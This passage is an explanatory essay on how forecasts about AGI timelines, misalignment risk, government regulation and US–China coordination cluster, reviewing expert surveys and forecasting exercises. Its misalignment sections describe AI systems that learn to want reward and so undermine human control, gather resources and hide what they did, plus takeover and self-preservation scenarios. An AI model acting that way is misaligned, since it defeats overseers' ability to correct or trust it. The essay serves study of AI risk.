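# Why beliefs about AI timelines, governance and misalignment risk come in clusters, and what follows for strategy

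## The four questions and what it means for beliefs to move together

Debate about how to govern advanced artificial intelligence depends on four disputed forecasts. The first is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, will arrive. The others are whether such AI would stay under human control, what governments will do, and whether rival states could agree on limits. These are separate questions, but people's answers to them are often correlated. Knowing that someone expects AGI within a few years, for example, may help predict how dangerous they think it is and which policies they think would help.

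A recent example is Paul Christiano's opening talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He later headed safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began with what he called his most important sentence, saying he thinks there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

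That sentence contains at least three forecasts. The first is that AI able to overpower human institutions will exist by late 2029. The second is that those systems will pursue goals that nobody meant them to have. The third is about how society will respond, and it is easier to miss because it is in the conditions that Christiano attached. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at about 50%. He hopes for much better odds because he doesn't expect the world to take that path, but he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. So "high risk" is a joint probability, the chance that several things all happen, and it already includes a guess about how society will behave.

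Christiano had set out the same pieces two months earlier in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He called these numbers subjective beliefs and did not claim to have derived them from a model. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that by November he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from one half to about two thirds.

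Most of the change in Christiano's view seems to be in his timing. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off gradually and be made safe. But in 2023 he was already telling an interviewer, in remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted, that the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be as high as 50-50. The date looked distant then; Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gave Christiano's timelines that year as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The old 50-50 matches the new coin flip only loosely, because the first supposes human-level AI and the second supposes the fastest possible development. The newsletter writer Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also concluded that, apart from the timing, this is close to the world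 Christiano might have described in 2016.

### The four questions

**When will AGI arrive?** A person's *timelines* are the probabilities they assign to AGI arriving in different years. These mean little unless the person specifies the milestone. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several that people conflate, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions stop mattering, and when AI visibly takes over. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two narrower definitions. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually every task, which is a higher bar than AGI.

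On those definitions, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They give the expert-dominating system a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

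Others doubt that a rapid run-up is near at all. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each further unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their case. Ezra Karger and colleagues presented three scenarios for progress to 2030 to economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). The superforecasters leaned towards slower progress, but group averages hide much of the disagreement. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, stresses how widely people differed within every group.

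Much of the dispute depends on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest single reason they changed their dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that real work there is messier than benchmarks, and that the length of task AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the aggressive forecasts implied. The two sides are looking at different companies, and METR relied partly on data that Anthropic has not published, so outsiders cannot directly compare the two sets of figures.

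Such a question is a *crux*, meaning that its answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Until better data settle it, forecasters' past accuracy offers some guidance. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected progress to be slower than it was, AI experts had made the same mistake to a lesser degree, and company leaders had expected slightly too much. This supports the earlier dates, though accuracy over 18 months of steady improvement is weaker evidence about a jump to full automation.

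Timelines also don't determine *takeoff speed*, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Christiano expects a fast takeoff. He writes in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the six months after full automation of AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Someone else could accept his date for automation but expect AI to take decades to go from human-level to far beyond it.

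**How likely is misalignment to end in catastrophe?** *Misalignment risk* is the chance that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, with catastrophic results. Christiano worries about AI agents that developers train by rewarding high scores. If such an agent learns to want the reward, it may find that undermining human control, gathering resources and hiding what it has done all help to get it.

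Informed people's estimates range from zero to about 50%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%, and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% a reasonable estimate. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports both views, along with that of the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who sees serious dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons but no credible route to extinction in the near term. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the premise that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others, and must still learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent",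 in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and later models will surpass people if the trend continues.

These figures do not all measure the same event. Hubinger's figure is for every human dying within ten years. Christiano's is for losing control within three years, and he counts a takeover as a catastrophe even if everyone survives it. One person could therefore accept both figures without contradiction.

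Expecting advanced AI early doesn't commit anyone to a high estimate of risk either. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, expects AI to start improving itself recursively within a year, yet he puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He told Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will keep any single system from taking control of the future.

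**How far will governments direct or restrict development?** They could leave companies to regulate themselves, require licensing and inspection, run a state project, or ban development. American politics pointed in several directions in the autumn of 2026. *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, a weekly roundup by Shapira, linked to reports of a White House event where the biggest AI companies promised to regulate themselves, a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a leaked split among the president's senior aides over AI policy. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

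People often answer this question without saying so. When Lifland and colleagues forecast a date "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", they set government action aside, so a reader who thinks such action is likely should expect a later date. Zvi likewise says that timelines lengthen if companies or governments act together to limit the pace. Recommending a slowdown is also different from predicting one. Lifland and colleagues urge an industry-wide pause, but they may or may not expect one.

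**Will rival states coordinate?** The states in question are mainly the United States and China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged slower development, with a caveat about China and a call for chip controls, and China rejected the idea, according to a headline in the same roundup by Shapira. Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take both domestic and international coordination. A person can believe that and still expect the coordination to fail. In the conversation that Zvi reviews, Christiano also worries that if a laboratory built a very powerful system and held it back, there would be a good chance of someone stealing the system or the methods for building it. Someone who shares that worry may think a slowdown by one country alone is worth little.

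### Clusters and visions

A *belief cluster* is a set of answers to different questions that the same people tend to hold. One cluster might combine the beliefs that AGI will arrive before 2030, that misalignment risk is high and that governments are too slow. A *governance vision* is a high-level view of how the world could get safely through the arrival of very capable AI. Writers also call it a strategic vision, a strategic perspective or a theory of victory. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, uses "theory of victory" more narrowly, for a description of how the world avoids an existential catastrophe.

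The researcher Matthijs Maas joined the two ideas in a series of posts that began with *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022). He defines a strategic perspective as a cluster of correlated views on long-term AI governance, with four components:

- broadly shared assumptions about the main technical and political facts of the problem, such as timelines or the difficulty of alignment;
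- a loose theory of victory, or story of how solving the problem would look;
- a set of historical analogies that people use for comparison and guidance;
- intermediate goals, together with near-term actions that would serve them.

Only the first component consists of answers to questions like the four above. The others contain things that nobody could infer from a forecast, such as which historical episodes seem relevant. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still want different policies.

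Maas names fourteen perspectives, ranging from backing one developer in the race to making sure nobody ever builds AGI, and leaves a fifteenth blank for any he has not thought of. When a reader objected that they identified with ten of the perspectives, Maas agreed that people can combine them and said he meant only loosely coherent clusters of views. His own preferences depend on timelines and the odds of alignment. By default he favours a mixed portfolio. If timelines were extremely short and alignment had fair odds of success, he would turn to policies written specifically for advanced AI and to technical work on aligning the first AGI. If alignment looked very unlikely to succeed, he would switch to delaying or preventing AGI.

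### Three ways for beliefs to move together

"Short timelines go with high risk" could mean any of three things.

The claim that beliefs move together could describe a *correlation across people*, where knowing a person's answer to one question helps predict their answer to another. A single exception, such as Narayanan, does not refute a correlation. The claim could also describe a *conditional probability*, the probability that one person gives to an event, assuming that another event happens. Christiano's coin flip is an example, since it is conditional on the fastest possible development. Or the claim could describe a *causal link* in the world, where changing one thing would change the other, regardless of what anyone believes.

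Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election and the economy to distinguish conditional forecasts from causal ones. With a few invented numbers, the same example can distinguish all three.

Imagine a town where every voter makes the same forecast. They think it equally likely that the economy is already turning down or that it is sound. If it is turning down, they give the opposition an 80% chance of winning the election and put the chance of a recession next year at 40%. If it is sound, their figures are 20% and 10%. They also believe, correctly, that who wins will make no difference to the economy. Overall they put the chance of a recession at 25%. But ask them to suppose that the opposition wins, and the figure rises:

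P(recession, given an opposition win) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.17 / 0.50 = 34%

The rise occurs because a win would indicate that a downturn has probably begun. The downturn is a *common cause*, a third factor that makes two events (or two beliefs) move together even though neither influences the other. The voters' forecasts therefore link the two events, but there is no correlation across people because everyone in town gives the same answers.

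In a divided version of the town, half the voters are certain that a downturn has begun, and they put the chance of an opposition win at 80% and of a recession at 40%. The other half are certain that the economy is sound and answer 20% and 10%. A pollster who hears one voter's election forecast can now work out that voter's recession forecast exactly. Yet no individual's forecast links the two events. A voter who is sure of the downturn keeps the recession figure at 40% when asked to suppose that the opposition wins. The average answers are still 50% and 25%, as they were when everyone agreed, so a pollster could not tell the two towns apart from the averages alone.

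A causal link can also exist without any link between people's beliefs. Suppose every voter is sure that the economy is sound, answers 20% and 10%, and treats the two events as unrelated. Suppose also that the opposition's budget contains a tax change that would cause a recession, but nobody has read that part of it.

The difference matters when someone wants to act. In the town where everyone agreed, voting against the opposition to prevent a recession would have achieved nothing, even though the 34% was a sound forecast. Similarly, a forecaster may give catastrophe a higher probability if AGI comes early, but that is an argument for delay only if the early date itself adds to the danger, for example by leaving less time for safety work.

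It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer how the world works from what people believe. Convergence Analysis describes a project in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features of the AI future with a total of 47 possible values, which allow more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts on each feature and used a computational method to find the four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis notes that these scenarios may capture how expert forecasts cluster very well, but are only as accurate about the future as the forecasts themselves.

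## What surveys show about how strongly the beliefs cluster

To measure a correlation across people, a researcher needs the same respondents' answers to at least two questions. Most surveys of opinion on AI don't provide these, because their organisers ask about only one of the four questions or publish only group averages, which are not enough, as the example of the two towns showed.

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no correlation. An r of 0.25 is weak. At that level, if the answers to both questions follow bell curves, a person in the top half on one question has about a 58% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated.

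### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the most direct survey test for clusters. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

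In the main part of the survey, respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short article, and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field transcribed 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, used the language model Claude to extract their main objections, and reworded the top nine. The articles ranged from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a magazine piece that never mentions AGI, and the ratings changed too little to show that any of them had an effect.

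The table gives the statements in shortened form, with the share of all respondents who agreed before reading and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
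| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
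| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers firmly reject the ideas that AGI is too distant to worry about, that people overstate the risks, and that an off switch will always work. Academics and people in industry are near the middle of the scale on all three. The groups barely differ on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself.

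Field then drew a network, joining two beliefs with a line if their correlation was at least 0.25 and its p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong if the two beliefs were unrelated. With around 100 respondents, the correlation threshold is the stricter condition, and chance would produce fewer than one line on average among all the possible pairs. The network includes the five statements with the strongest correlations, plus answers to a separate question about when people want AGI built.

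Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster believe that AI will have no goals of its own, that the risks are overstated, and that an off switch will deal with bad behaviour. They tend to want AGI sooner and to know less of the vocabulary of AI safety. People in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster believe that AI will develop a drive for self-preservation on its own and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. They know more safety theory and favour more caution. Respondents who want AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch question, while those who never want it averaged 1.8. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

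The clustering of these beliefs doesn't mean that the respondents form two camps. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with one statement from each cluster. Correlations like Field's can arise when opinions vary smoothly and most people are somewhere in the middle.

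The five statements in the network also all concern danger and control. We would expect people who think AI will have no goals of its own to also tend to think that people could switch it off. So the network mostly shows that answers about misalignment, one of the four questions, correlate with each other. Only the item about when to build AGI concerns more than misalignment.

That item is about when people *want* AGI, which is only weak evidence of when they expect it. The item closest to a forecast is the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field says that it correlates highly with other beliefs, but it combines a date with a judgement about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI next year would disagree with it, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks it will be extremely dangerous.

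The figures for safety researchers also come from very few people, almost certainly seven, since all their averages in the table are multiples of one seventh (for instance, 1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded Field's study.

Even so small a group can affect the correlations when Field pools the professions. Suppose that within each profession, a person's view of the risks told you nothing about their view of the off switch. The pooled sample would still show a correlation, because anyone who strongly rejected one statement would be more likely to be a safety researcher, and so more likely to reject the other. Field's published figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Leaving out people in other jobs, the sample is about 72% academics, 18% industry and 10% safety researchers. For each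 profession, multiply its share by its distance from the overall average on each of the two statements, add up the results, and divide by the two standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread):

r from pooling alone = (0.72 × 0.12 × 0.21 + 0.18 × 0.42 × (−0.02) + 0.10 × (−1.58) × (−1.44)) / (1.19 × 1.32) ≈ 0.16

Nearly all of this comes from the safety researchers, the last term in the sum. The same calculation for "too far away" and "overstate" gives about 0.12. So pooling alone could not lift either pair over Field's threshold of 0.25, but it could account for more than half of the first pair's correlation if that correlation only just reached the threshold.

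### Dates and risk among safety leaders

A February 2026 survey directly tested how beliefs about AI timing relate to beliefs about risk. It was sent to attendees before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopt it. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI and their probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100.

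The median year was 2033, with dates running from 2027 to 2045 and the middle half of respondents between 2031 and 2036. Estimates of the risk varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and the middle half between 14% and 50%.

People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but only weakly. The correlation was −0.25 (negative because an earlier year goes with a higher probability), so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Someone whose date is one standard deviation earlier than average (probably about four years in this group) would typically put the risk about six percentage points higher, which is small compared with the estimates' standard deviation of 24 points. With only 59 people, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.48 to zero. In Field's network, this pair would have met the condition on size but narrowly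 missed the one on chance, with a p-value of about 0.056.

The correlation might be stronger in a broader group. Few people who expect AGI in 2080 go to a summit like this one, and when almost everyone's date falls within a decade or so, differences in dates can't predict much. (Selection into the field can distort the correlation in other ways too.) Ambiguity about what counts as disempowerment probably weakened the correlation further. Some respondents excluded futures that human values still shaped, but others may have included them, so two people who expected the same future could have reported different risks. Several respondents also said their dates would have been earlier if the definition of AGI had left out physical work.

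The risk question also covered catastrophe from any cause, not only misalignment. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The −0.25 correlation therefore only roughly measures how views on timing relate to views on misalignment.

Respondents with different AGI timelines differed more in their priorities than in their risk estimates. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less of the community's resources on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. Perhaps people who expect AGI early see the work as more urgent without thinking the danger much greater, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason.

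### Risk views and preferred policies

An earlier survey included the questions needed to link views on risk to views on policy. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 replied. Each respondent described a theory of victory and said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing extreme risk from AI but broader than a single intervention. An example from global health is developing cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and said when they expected transformative AI.

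Because the same people answered all these questions, their answers could show whether people who see high risk prefer different goals, and whether timing or risk better predicts what they prefer. But the public announcement contains no results, so it doesn't show how the answers correlate. Rethink Priorities keeps the results in a separate folder and asks readers to follow a policy on what they share from it. The answers are also old. A team member later noted that the survey predated ChatGPT and other events that Rethink Priorities would have had to take into account in a newer version.

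The summit survey also asked respondents to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significant extra resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. So a group with a median risk estimate of 25% mostly wanted more work on institutions. But the organisers did not break these choices down by risk estimate, so the results don't show whether the respondents who put the risk at 70% wanted different things from those who put it at 10%.

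### More positions than two camps allow

Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who does not specialise in AI policy, once listed thirteen positions on AGI that had come up over about ten years of conversations and reading. Many of them don't fit into a pair of camps. Four accept that AGI would be a huge event or a deadly one, but they lead to very different behaviour:

- work on alignment, because the odds are decent;
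- do nothing, because nothing would help;
- try to stop AGI, although it is a long shot;
- don't worry about dying, because the AI will matter more morally than people do.

Another four views are that AGI should be built quickly, either because it will be wonderful and nearly free of risk, because Western countries must get there before China, because the world needs the growth to avoid a violent decline, or because God would want it to go well. One view is that many small companies should build narrow products, to draw talent and attention away from general-purpose AI, and another is that development should be open, partly to reduce fear. The remaining three are that discrimination matters most, that "AGI" is a meaningless concept, and that there is basically no chance of transformative AI in the next 30 to 100 years.

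Gooen concluded that people disagree along several dimensions, and that neither short versus long timelines nor danger versus safety captures the disagreements. The list partly supports this. Someone who wants to beat China to AGI may have the same timelines and fears as someone who wants to stop AGI, and differ only on whether rival states could ever agree. But Gooen wrote the list in a few hours and didn't count how many people hold each view. The positions also overlap, as Maas's fourteen perspectives do.

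*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises firmer evidence from a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues. Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents into types by the pattern of their answers, and found five types. The largest, with 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% were "ambiguous", 21% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and almost none were indifferent. The largest group's answers don't fit a split into two camps, in which people who see great danger would see little benefit.

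O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. In one question, they asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, then sorted the answers into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, and alignment and control to 4.0%. Only 0.2% mentioned geopolitics. The debate between people who fear AI takeover and people who dismiss it therefore leaves out what most respondents worried about most.

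In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Yet they were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. In Field's survey, by contrast, respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to play down the danger.

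The two results can both be true, because a group can be more worried and more enthusiastic than another without any of its members being both. Even among those who think AGI is inevitable, about 95% named a worry other than extinction, so the few who fear extinction may not be the ones who want AI developed quickly. Calling AGI inevitable is also a poor measure of when someone expects it, since a person who expects it in 2150 can call it inevitable, and the survey didn't define AGI.

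A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% might still name misinformation as their biggest worry because it is already happening, so the share who think existential risk is substantial could be higher than 3.4%. Respondents look much more worried when surveys ask for probabilities. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued, though the definition of catastrophe was broad and included $100 billion in damage.

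In the *FAQ* on its own rival survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts puts O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own, and objects that they excluded a fifth of completed surveys. The 4% matches the number of responses O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, while their own figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They in turn argue that when AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities of extinction, it treats them as privileged forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. A low response rate makes the exact percentages doubtful, but if researchers were really split into two camps, only a very unrepresentative sample would produce a long list of worries with none above 11%.

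The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compares a "concerned" group, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, with sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. But the organisers brought those 22 people together because they disagreed.

### What the expert panel adds

The best prospect for measuring more of these correlations is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Because the institute surveys the same people each time, it can match each person's answers across surveys.

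Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. That is enough disagreement for clusters to form, but these figures don't show whether the people who are unusual on one question are also unusual on others. The differences between professions were small and rarely statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Field, who found a large gap between safety researchers and everyone else, because the panel's comparison has no separate category for safety researchers.

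By mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had put several of the four questions to this panel. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This standard is easier than the summit's in that it leaves out physical work, yet the panel's date is 17 years later. The gap suggests that the summit survey covered a narrow range of opinion.

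*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey on catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work. These conditional forecasts connect fast progress with danger, but they don't show that experts who *expect* rapid progress see more risk than other experts do.

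The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel has now answered questions about timing, catastrophic risk and government action, but the institute's summaries of these two surveys give the median answer to each question and don't show whether the experts with the earliest AGI dates also gave the highest risk estimates or expected the most government action.

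Anyone who calculates those correlations will need to pay close attention to the wording. Early reports from the panel gave the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030 as 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute changed this description after criticism. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert could expect a minority of colleagues to say this while being quite sure that progress would not be rapid.

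In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) analysed why experts disagree about what AI will do to the economy. Most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how fast AI will progress, so agreeing on timelines would leave most of it unresolved. The economists in the study gave the fastest scenario only a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The study concerns growth and jobs, and views on misalignment might follow a different pattern.

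### The six pairings

Of the six possible pairs among the four questions, only timing and risk has a published correlation between people's forecasts in the surveys above. That correlation is weak and uncertain, and it is based on 59 people with similar backgrounds. Claims about how the other five pairs are related are based on impressions.

| Pairing | What the surveys measured across people |
|---|---|
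| Timing and misalignment risk | r = −0.25 among 59 safety leaders, for catastrophe from any cause |
| Timing and government action | No correlation, although the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered both questions |
| Timing and international coordination | Nothing |
| Misalignment risk and government action | No correlation between forecasts; Field links views on risk to how soon people want AGI |
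| Misalignment risk and international coordination | Nothing |
| Government action and international coordination | Nothing |

Field's link between risk and the desired pace of development is the closest any of these surveys comes to the fourth row, but it concerns what people *want*, not what they predict. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of foreign-policy experts said that a serious AI accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. That finding calls for similar caution, because it concerns the effects of those events and doesn't show that people who expect accidents also expect coordination.

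The impressions behind the other five pairings come from conversations, lists like Gooen's and the public statements of well-known people. They may be right, but they probably make the clusters look tighter than they are, because a person whose views all match is easier to remember than one with an odd mixture.

A modest survey could measure the missing pairs. A researcher needs about 123 people, roughly twice as many as answered at the summit, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 at the usual standard of significance. A panel of 339 could detect a correlation as weak as about 0.15 if nearly everyone answered both questions.

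## An experiment that looked for the questions dividing two camps

Those correlations don't show which other answers people would revise if they learned that one was wrong. Finding that out requires asking people what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 with the two groups mentioned above, 11 people "concerned" about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their views.

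### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed its forecasts much over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for worrying about AI, so the new project gave a smaller group more time.

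Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the work. The organisers expected the concerned group to answer above 10%. Everyone forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

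Participants argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. In the calls, each had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them, including one who halved a forecast of 60%, attributed this to the political and public reaction to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them (another corrected a typing error), but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

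Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result counted against the concerned camp, because an argument that can't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. But those records mostly come from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has a record of forecasting 77 years ahead.

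### What an answer would teach one person

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 questions. Each forecaster spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. All but one would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because a consistent forecaster's two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of the event, must average to their present forecast of catastrophe.

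Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a concerned person who puts catastrophe at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the forecast drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent person can't expect new information to raise or lower their estimate on average, because if they did, they should change it now. They can still expect the estimate to move, and *value of information* measures how far. In percentage points, this person expects a shift of 0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5.
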